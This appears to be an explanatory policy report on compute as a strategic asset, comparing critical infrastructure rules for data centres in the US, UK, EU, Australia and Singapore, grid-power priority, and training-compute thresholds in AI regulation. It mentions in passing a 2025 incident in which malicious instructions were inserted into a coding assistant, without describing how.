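# Compute as a strategic asset: critical infrastructure status, grid priority and training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

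## What are compute, critical infrastructure and compute thresholds?

Compute, short for computing power, means both the machines that carry out calculations and the calculations themselves. Developers run an enormous number of calculations to build a modern AI model, then need many processors to run it for customers. Data and algorithms matter too, but people can copy them at almost no cost, whereas the hardware has to be housed, costs billions of dollars and uses electricity that other customers also want. Governments have taken two separate kinds of interest in compute.

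Governments can officially designate data centres or supercomputers as critical infrastructure, the category for systems, such as power stations and waterworks, whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health and safety. The legal tests for designation differ from country to country. Governments can also help a facility get electricity. A new data centre normally waits in a queue while the grid operator studies whether the network can supply it. A government can move some projects forward in that queue, or decide whose supply the operator cuts first when power runs short.

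The other policy, the compute threshold, applies to models. Legislators set a number of operations, and a developer who uses more than that to train a model takes on extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The count serves as a proxy for what the model can do and how much harm could follow, which are much harder to measure.

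Critical infrastructure status applies to buildings and compute thresholds apply to models, so a country can adopt either policy without the other. A data centre that stores bank records may qualify for protection even if no one has ever trained a model there. A model trained in Tennessee is subject to the European threshold once its developer offers it in Europe, whatever the status of the building in Tennessee.

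### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP/s, with the slash, means floating-point operations per second and measures a machine's speed.

Heim and Koessler work through a case with one processor. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the kind of arithmetic common in AI. In a week of running at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At the same rate a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold, and a thousand of them would need one year. (Real training runs never hold the top speed throughout, so they take longer.)

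Confusing total operations with operations per second leads to very large errors. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, with a measured speed of 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At that speed, it would perform 10^25 operations in 53 days. A reader who mistakes the speed for a total will conclude that LineShine falls short of the 10^25 threshold by a factor of several million, and one who mistakes the threshold for a speed will conclude that no computer comes near it.

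Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse because regulators have used both, sometimes in one document. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is an example. It required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, however the clusters were used (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A regulator who knows a cluster's speed can therefore work out which models its owner could train there, but not which models the owner has trained.

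Speeds also depend on the kind of arithmetic. Scientific simulations mostly use numbers 64 binary digits (bits) long, while AI can use 16 or 8, which take much less work. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on the standard test and 7.92 on one that allows shorter numbers, IT-Online reported. Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had an estimated capacity of 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large AI sites. That is about a thousand times LineShine's result on the standard test. The real gap is smaller, though still large, because the Colossus 2 figure is an estimated capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, while LineShine's is a measured result for 64-bit arithmetic.

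### From processors to models

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally designed to draw images and can perform many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. A cluster's processors are usually close together because moving data over long distances slows the work. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses these processors.

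One cluster can span several buildings. Amazon's Project Rainier, for example, had a million Trainium2 chips running Anthropic's AI model Claude in October 2025, spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). One data centre may also run many unrelated jobs for several customers.

Those jobs fall into two groups, training and inference. In training, the developer feeds large amounts of data to a model, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and the computer alters the numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training a leading model is one huge job. Running a single copy takes far less compute, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues, but there are so many copies and customers that inference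 soon uses more compute in total than training. They cite Google's figure that inference took 60% of the energy for its machine-learning work from 2019 to 2021, and an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Those figures are old, but Albergotti's report that most of the Rainier chips were doing inference is consistent with them.

A threshold on training compute does not cover this later use. A company can use several data centres to serve a model to a hundred million people without adding to the model's training compute.

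Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would fail against the worst risks. Regulators could not find every copy of a model, because models can be stolen and run on modest hardware. Some models might also do damage out of proportion to the setting in which people use them, even inside the developer's offices before release. This is a good argument for oversight during development, but it doesn't establish that a count of training operations identifies the right models.

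### Public supercomputers and commercial AI data centres

Both kinds of facility link thousands of processors to work on large problems, and newspapers call both of them supercomputers, but they have different owners and mostly do different things.

The five fastest machines on the TOP500 are all at public research centres. LineShine, the fastest, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. The next three are at American national laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne), and the fifth is at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Scientists and government engineers use such machines for work such as forecasting severe weather, modelling earthquake hazards, designing aircraft and analysing the output of particle accelerators (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025). Many of these jobs need 64-bit arithmetic because small errors would otherwise build up over millions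 of interacting quantities.

Companies build commercial AI data centres to train models and sell their use. Often one company owns the chips and another uses them. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and OpenAI uses Oracle's at Abilene, Texas. SpaceXAI builds models at Colossus 2 and also supplies compute there to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The split between owner and user matters for the two policies because a duty attached to the New Carlisle building would probably fall on Amazon, while one attached to a model trained there would fall on Anthropic.

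Deelman and colleagues point out that the line between public and commercial computing is blurring, because researchers now train AI models on public machines as well. Money has moved decisively to the commercial side. Only 27 of the 500 computers on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest in its history. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese report on the same ranking, cites Epoch AI's estimate that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the compute that a government might regard as a national asset therefore belongs to private companies. The shift also affects what public laboratories can buy. Chipmakers now design for the AI market, which uses low-precision numbers, and Deelman and colleagues see a real risk that future chips will suit scientific simulation badly.

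### How large the largest sites are

LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). The largest commercial site has about thirty times that capacity. Epoch AI puts these five at the top:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power for computing (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
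| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts use it as a common unit because processors differ in capacity, which makes raw counts misleading. Epoch AI estimates that the 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors Colossus 2 opened with equalled 278,000 H100s. The nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips then running at New Carlisle equalled about 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Power capacity can also be a misleading measure of compute, since New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth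 less compute.

These are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, so the order of the table is only approximate. The figures exclude cooling, which together with other overheads adds another 20% to 50%. They also show capacity rather than use, and sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

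The numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site by compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and on 6 November 2026 its ranking by power still put New Carlisle first. Musk said in September that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 newer GB300 processors and that another 660,000 would follow by the end of the year, according to 驱动之家's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts the company's total after that addition at about 1.44 million processors, including those at the older Colossus 1, a separate data centre in Memphis. Musk's schedule is open to some doubt, since it implies about 3 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, and in August Epoch AI projected 1.8 million for early 2027.

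### Why compute attracts governments

Sastry and colleagues name four properties of compute that lead officials to use it to regulate AI: outsiders can detect it, owners can withhold it, its quantity can be measured, and very few companies make the chips that provide it.

Detection has become easier as sites have grown. AI supercomputers were described in 2024 as using up to dozens of megawatts, and a site using a thousand is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the private group finds such sites and estimates their size from satellite images, permits, news and company statements. Its analysts counted 121 chillers beside the Colossus 2 building in September 2025 and inferred cooling for 200 megawatts. The method works in China too, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. But owners could build underground or inside another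 industrial plant, and sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Satellite images also don't show which model is running inside. To learn that, regulators would need the owner to monitor and report on customers' work, which would clearly reduce privacy.

Withholding works because chips are physical. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and nobody else can use it while one customer does. Ideas are harder to withhold. The American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A finished model is similarly hard to withhold, since people can copy it almost for free once its weights leak or its developer publishes them. Control over chips therefore gives a government the most influence before and during training, and much less afterwards.

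Sastry and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure compute. An inspector can count the chips and measure their speed, their memory and the capacity of the links between them. A developer can count the operations used to train a model. Compute thresholds use this second count to sort models into groups, without restricting anyone's access to chips. Neither Sastry and colleagues nor Heim and Koessler found a standard method for counting operations, but compute is still far easier to quantify than the talent of a research team.

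In early 2024, the supply chain for advanced AI chips depended on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market. A government with influence over one of these companies could cut off a rival's supply, and the United States used export controls to do so. Sastry and colleagues warned that such controls would push their targets to build substitutes. LineShine looks like an example. 翁 reports that the Shenzhen centre, unable to get American GPUs, built the fastest machine on the TOP500 entirely from Chinese-developed general-purpose processors. Horinger runs on Huawei's own AI chips, but it has only about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A larger Alibaba site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026, less than a tenth of what Colossus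 2 has now.

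## What changes when a facility is classed as critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure status can bring a data centre government help, such as warnings about attackers and support after a break-in. It can also require the operator to meet security standards, undergo inspections and report incidents by a deadline. The United States mostly offers help and asks for cooperation, while the European Union and Australia impose duties and fine operators who neglect them. The United Kingdom gave its data centres the status in 2024 without any duties, and Parliament has not yet passed the bill that would add them. None of these regimes gives a data centre a right to electricity, although people who debate the status often assume it does.

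### United States

Soon after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition is in section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code, and most federal policy still relies on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Because the definition depends entirely on consequences, a site's size, cost and number of chips matter only as clues to what would happen if it stopped. Shutting down an enormous data center that only trains models for a week might have little effect outside the company using it, but shutting down a modest one that holds hospital records would also affect hospitals and their patients.

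Presidential directives divide US critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, dams, financial services, communications and information technology. Each sector has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, which works with companies on threats to the sector as a whole. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates all 16 sectors and is the lead agency for eight of them.

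Data centres have no critical infrastructure sector of their own. Sites that host cloud services fit within the information technology sector, and sites where telephone and internet networks connect fit within communications. CISA leads both sectors. But HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, a commentary by the former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, lists data centre operators among the industries that don't fit well into any one sector because they serve many at once.

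To decide when an industry deserves a sector of its own, CISA proposed a test in 2021. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, in which the advocacy group calls for a separate AI sector, sets out its four conditions:

1. The candidate is a group of assets, systems or networks that perform common functions for the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
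3. Existing rules and institutions don't manage the risks to the whole sector well enough.
4. The sector would gain something real from the coordination that comes with the status.

Only the second condition concerns the industry's importance. A vital industry can still fail the test if an existing sector already covers it adequately, which is why it matters so much to the argument over a new sector that data centres fit only loosely into the existing ones.

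Operators of critical infrastructure receive security help, often for free. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software, real-time threat intelligence, and access to federal security programmes such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. Agencies also use critical infrastructure status to decide whom to help first when they cannot help everyone.

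That help is worth less than it was two years ago. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump and has cut back its assistance to operators. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that the agency published a strategy in October with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services. A company that joined a sector today would compete with other operators for help from a smaller staff.

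Critical infrastructure status alone requires almost nothing of an American company. Some sectors have strict regulators, but those regulators get their powers from other laws. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would regulate nuclear plants even if they were not classed as critical infrastructure.

Congress has imposed one general duty, through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Covered companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty does not take effect until CISA completes a rule defining which companies are covered. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024. Two years later it was still gathering comments, with town hall meetings set for June (Federal Register, 2026). A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security had prevented an earlier round of meetings, according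 to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

Under the proposal, companies would place themselves in the sector that best matched their work, and those above a set headcount or revenue would have to report. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could cover a company even if none of its individual sites met the 2001 definition. The big cloud companies would exceed any plausible size limit. A developer that rents all its computing power might have to work out whether it belongs to a sector.

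### CIPAC, ANCHOR-CI and the return to asset lists

The system depends on cooperation between companies and officials, who from 2006 met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Its meetings were exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committees to the public. The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Operators felt blindsided, and many lost threat intelligence and support they relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

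CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), was established on 1 July 2026. *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (Rural Health Information Hub, 2026) describes it as an advisory body. It cannot order companies to do anything, and its meetings are exempt from the open-meetings law. Like CIPAC, it has councils for sectors and for problems that cross sectors, and it adds councils for regions and industries. An industry council could give data centre operators the home that Murray says they lack.

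ANCHOR-CI differs from CIPAC in two ways that may put companies off. Sector councils used to organise themselves and choose their own members, but CISA now approves the councils, their leaders and all their members. ANCHOR-CI's founding notice also leaves out CIPAC's liability protection, which let executives discuss an incident as a group without antitrust or regulatory trouble, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The omission could matter a good deal in cloud computing, where the companies with the most information to share about attacks are direct competitors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that it remains an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on CIPAC.

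CISA is changing what it regards as critical, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it is moving from whole sectors towards the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, such as grid connections, communications networks and health care databases. He said that the things that make AI work, including data centres, are "probably critical", while AI itself is derived from them. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop. A large AI data centre could therefore gain critical infrastructure status without a new sector or a presidential directive.

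The government has tried listing assets before, with poor results. Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had listed subway stations separately. Congress tightened the process in 2007, and by May 2021 a classified priority list had shrunk to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. But CISA and other users told government auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use. According to the Congressional Research Service, these failures led policymakers to focus on functions, such as keeping electricity or communications going by whatever means, instead of particular buildings.

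AI computing would bring back the old problem of how to count assets. Amazon's Project Rainier is a single system spread over three states, so an official could list it as one asset or as several. If the work can move between buildings, losing one may do little harm, and a list of buildings would then overstate how critical each is. Andersen's approach is easier to manage with a reduced staff, but CISA has so far announced nothing that shows it has solved the problem of choosing.

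### United Kingdom

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, which put them alongside energy, water and the emergency services. Ministers needed no act of Parliament, since the designation is an administrative label. They required nothing of operators in return, but promised a team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and help coordinating the emergency services in an incident.

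The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the country regards data centres as critical but sets no minimum requirements for their cyber security or resilience. The paper describes how two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave in July 2022. No attacker was involved, and better cooling would have helped more than threat intelligence. Three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems, and the trust spent £1.4 million on its response.

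The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill the gap by making data centres an "essential service" under 2018 regulations. The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, the data centre duties will start only when ministers make further regulations.

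The bill, first published as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), sorts data centres by rated IT load, meaning the power supplied to the installed computers in normal operation. The cutoff is 1 megawatt for a site that serves others and 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" site, which a company runs solely for its own needs. Both cutoffs are very low by AI standards. LineShine draws about four times the higher one, and the capacity of Prometheus, which Meta owns and uses, is nearly seventy times as large. Any British site on that scale would fall under the rules, whether it served others or only its owner. The rules would also apply to facilities run by or for the state, except those of the intelligence agencies and those handling secret and top secret government data.

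Under the government's plan, operators would have to:

- register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, within three months of designation;
- take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep the service running;
- send a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72;
- tell customers whom the incident has probably harmed.

The reporting duty includes power and cooling failures that don't affect the computer networks, and near misses that could have had a significant impact. Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect premises, interview staff and impose fines, including daily ones. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October the government added a further amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the detail to follow in later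 regulations.

The effect of these duties would depend largely on the meaning of "appropriate and proportionate", which ministers have left to a code of practice and later regulations. Under this standard, Ofcom can require more of a site that holds hospital records than of one that renders films. Because the standard is still undefined, operators cannot yet estimate the cost of compliance.

### European Union

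European data centres already have duties under two directives that the EU adopted together in 2022. The more important one is NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. It applies to companies that provide data centre services if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Companies that meet these criteria have the duties automatically, without being individually selected.

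NIS2's definition of a data centre service includes the building, power distribution and cooling, but its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. The largest AI sites would therefore be treated differently depending on who uses them. If New Carlisle were in Europe, Amazon would have duties there because it supplies computing to Anthropic. Prometheus, which only Meta uses, would not count as a data centre service in Europe, though Meta might have duties for its social networks. Britain's 10-megawatt rule for enterprise sites would cover a site like Prometheus.

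Operators under NIS2 must assess their risks, keep backups, plan for crises, check their suppliers and control access to their systems. Their senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures. Operators must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and deliver a final report within a month. Regulators can inspect large operators at any time, but they need some sign that a medium-sized one has broken the rules before they act against it. For large operators, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

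The directive also benefits operators. Each country has an incident response team, which should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible and offer advice on request. A data centre company deals mainly with the country of its main EU establishment, rather than with every country where it has a building, so an Irish regulator may supervise a site in Sweden. Most governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, so the duties differed between countries for some time afterwards.

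The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other dangers, such as sabotage, floods and terrorism. Governments had until July 2026 to identify individual "critical entities" in eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure, which covers data centres. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the directive's main obligations, because NIS2 already requires protection against physical hazards as well as cyber attacks. A listed data centre can still receive guidance, training and exercises from its government. Listing also makes it an "essential" entity under NIS2 whatever its size, which brings the stricter supervision. Individual countries may impose stricter requirements.

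### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2018 and extended to data storage and processing in 2021, classes commercial data centres as critical based on their customers. A data centre qualifies if its operator knows that it mainly serves government bodies or mainly handles important data for operators of other critical infrastructure. Power capacity is not a criterion, so even a vast site would probably fall outside the definition if it only trained models for a private developer. The minister can also declare a particular asset critical.

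Operators must give the government details of who owns and controls the asset. They must keep a written programme for managing cyber, physical, staffing and supply-chain risks and report on it every year. They must also report cyber incidents to the authorities, within 12 hours if the impact on the asset is significant and within 72 hours if the incident is less serious. The 12-hour limit is half the time that Europe and the British bill allow.

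Australia also goes further than the others by not allowing operators to refuse government help. If an operator is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident, the minister can direct it to act. As a last resort in a cyber incident, and with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, the government can have its signals intelligence agency intervene in the company's systems. Technology companies objected strongly to this power while the law was in draft, arguing that outsiders who don't know a complex system may make things worse. The objection is especially strong for a large AI cluster, which few people outside the operator would understand. The safeguards make casual use of the power unlikely, but they don't address this concern.

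Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026, under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The law covers energy efficiency as well as security and resilience, and operators may also face action if they break their economic promises. Singapore therefore ties protection to wider conditions in a way that the other countries do not.

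### Does the status bring electricity?

The laws described above concern threats to a facility and the operator's response to them, rather than priority for grid power. If anything, they put the burden on the operator, because one with a duty to keep its service running has to prepare for the loss of outside power. A 2024 European Commission regulation, for example, requires data centre companies under NIS2 to protect their systems against failures of electricity and other utilities. The belief that critical infrastructure status brings grid priority probably arises because power stations and hospitals have the same status, and people expect a government to keep a hospital's lights on.

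Under section 824o-1 of title 16 of the US Code, the Secretary of Energy may order emergency measures to protect "critical electric infrastructure" during a grid security emergency, which only the president can declare. The statute limits that term to parts of the bulk power system, such as large power plants and transmission lines. A data centre is a customer of that system, not part of it, so an order would protect the equipment upstream but give the data centre no guarantee.

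The same section does let the Secretary designate a facility as critical to the country's defence if it is vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. Emergency orders may then protect the lines and plants that serve it. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14299 told the Secretary to begin this process for AI data centres located at Energy Department sites or operated in coordination with them. This is the closest that American law comes to linking protected status with electricity. But the designation is separate from membership of one of the 16 sectors, helps only in a declared emergency, and does not get a new site connected sooner.

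In Britain, quicker grid connections come from policies other than the 2024 designation. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, attributes them to the government's AI Growth Zones and to a voluntary covenant of October 2026, under which developers who meet certain tests get support. Ministers would hardly have needed either if the designation had carried a right to power. EU rules on electricity crises leave each country to decide which kinds of customer to protect from disconnection, and neither NIS2 nor the resilience directive puts data centres in that group. The Australian Act creates no right to power either.

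| Country | Whom the rules cover | What operators receive | What operators owe | Right to electricity from the status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies in 16 sectors; data centres partly, through information technology and communications | Threat intelligence, incident help, security software; a council seat if CISA approves | Nothing from the status alone; incident reports once CISA completes its rule | No. A separate defence designation can protect supply in a declared emergency |
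| United Kingdom | Data centres generally since 2024; under the bill, sites from 1 MW, or 10 MW if in-house | Threat monitoring, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre | Nothing yet; under the bill, security measures, reports within 24 and 72 hours, inspection | No. Faster connections come from separate policies |
| European Union | Medium and large data centre service companies, but not in-house sites | Advice from national incident response teams | Security measures, reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month, inspection | No. Each country chooses which customers to protect |
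| Australia | Commercial sites that mainly serve government, or mainly hold important data for other critical operators | Government help in serious incidents, which can be compulsory | Ownership details, a risk programme, reports within 12 or 72 hours | No |

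## Should AI data centres and supercomputers be classed as critical infrastructure?

Britain and Australia already class many data centres as critical, so the argument is now mostly an American one about whether data centres, or AI as a whole, should have their own critical infrastructure sector. On 29 April 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether the Department of Homeland Security has the powers, money and structure to defend telecoms networks, data centres and satellites, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026). CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that the chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the present system doesn't make clear which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre.

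Three of the four witnesses wanted some change. Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom saw a benefit in a separate council for data centres. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggested a sector combining data centres and cloud providers. Samuel Visner, who chairs the space industry's threat-sharing body, agreed that the government should treat data centres as critical. Scott Algeier, who runs the equivalent body for information technology, took no position on a new sector but said data centres were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure.

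In his written testimony, Montgomery (2026) was more cautious. He asked Congress to make space systems the 17th critical infrastructure sector, but for data centres he asked only that Congress require CISA to explain where they fit among the existing sectors.

### What happened when cloud data centres failed

Supporters of a new sector argue that many other industries depend on data centres and that a few companies run most of them. They usually say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of the market. CyberScoop reported this as a share of data centres, and ClearanceJobs as a share of American data centres. Montgomery's own source is a ranking of the world's cloud providers, so the number almost certainly describes the global market for cloud services. That is still a high concentration, but it is weak evidence about AI computing, where three of the five largest sites belong to SpaceXAI,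 Oracle and Meta, which are outside the top three cloud providers.

In October 2025 a fault struck the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find one another, in a single region of Amazon's cloud. The fault, which Montgomery calls a simple misconfiguration, lasted less than a day but disrupted the payment service Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Delta Airlines, AT&T, Zoom, the messaging service Signal and some global banks. It may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Montgomery argues that deliberate sabotage would have caused a longer and worse outage.

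On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, counts three sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres that can run AI. Montgomery counts two, and says one strike caused little disruption while the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without access to transport, food delivery and financial services. Iran claimed it wanted to find out what the sites did for American military and intelligence operations.

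These two events are good evidence that losing a shared cloud region can hurt people far beyond the company that runs it. They are weaker evidence for creating an American critical infrastructure sector, which would probably have prevented neither event. The October fault arose inside Amazon's systems, so there was no attacker for CISA to warn about. The March attacks took place abroad, and the American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the United States owes to privately owned American data centres in other countries.

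The evidence that the country depends on AI in particular is thinner. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where the output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people or national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications and that banks have used it to detect fraud for over a decade. But a count of uses doesn't show what would happen if they stopped. If an AI tool failed for a day, FDA staff could presumably review drug applications without it. Losing fraud detection would be a much bigger problem for a bank, which might have to block payments or accept more fraud.

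### Two proposals for a 17th sector

In June 2026 the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the 17th US critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as lead agency. President Trump could do this by amending National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 directive that lists the existing 16. The sector would include only sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, the threshold in Executive Order 14318, Trump's July 2025 order on data centre permits.

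The proposal also calls for federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security, more money and staff for CISA, and a permanent body to connect the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres. A data centre can fail because a pump or substation off site has failed, but different agencies currently oversee each of these facilities. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies both electricity and drinking water. An attacker with access to such a utility could cut off a data centre's power and cooling.

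Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much wider sector in August, which would include AI models, the data centres that run them, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The group argues that so many companies build on the same few models that one compromised model could harm all of them.

In one of its examples, from July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Guards and backup generators would not have stopped this attack, so there is good reason to include software if such attacks are the main danger. The case for including chips is harder to act on, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and an American designation gives CISA no authority over factories there.

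A wide AI sector would also go against precedent, because in 2024 the Biden administration declined to create sectors for space systems and for the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology). Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no regulator is adequate to AI's risks, and that AI faces unusual dangers such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

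This is a fair answer to the bioeconomy precedent, but it doesn't address the main objection to a space sector. AI runs through at least as many industries as satellites do, as the group's own evidence of dependence shows. Montgomery gives a better reply in arguing for a space sector. He says that when a technology is intertwined with many sectors, the government has all the more need of one agency with a clear view of the whole.

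### Objections to a new sector

Some people think the existing sectors are enough. Algeier's organisation already has a special interest group for data centre companies, and Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that either a new sector or existing ones could eventually cover the leading AI models. But the existing arrangements work less well in practice than they should. According to Montgomery, the latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. CISA gave government auditors a new one in September 2025 but appears not to have published it. A joint task force on supply chains for the two sectors that include data centres expired in January 2026, and the department had still not acted by April.

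These failures do little to support creating a 17th sector, though, because the same agency would have to write the new sector's plan and run its meetings.

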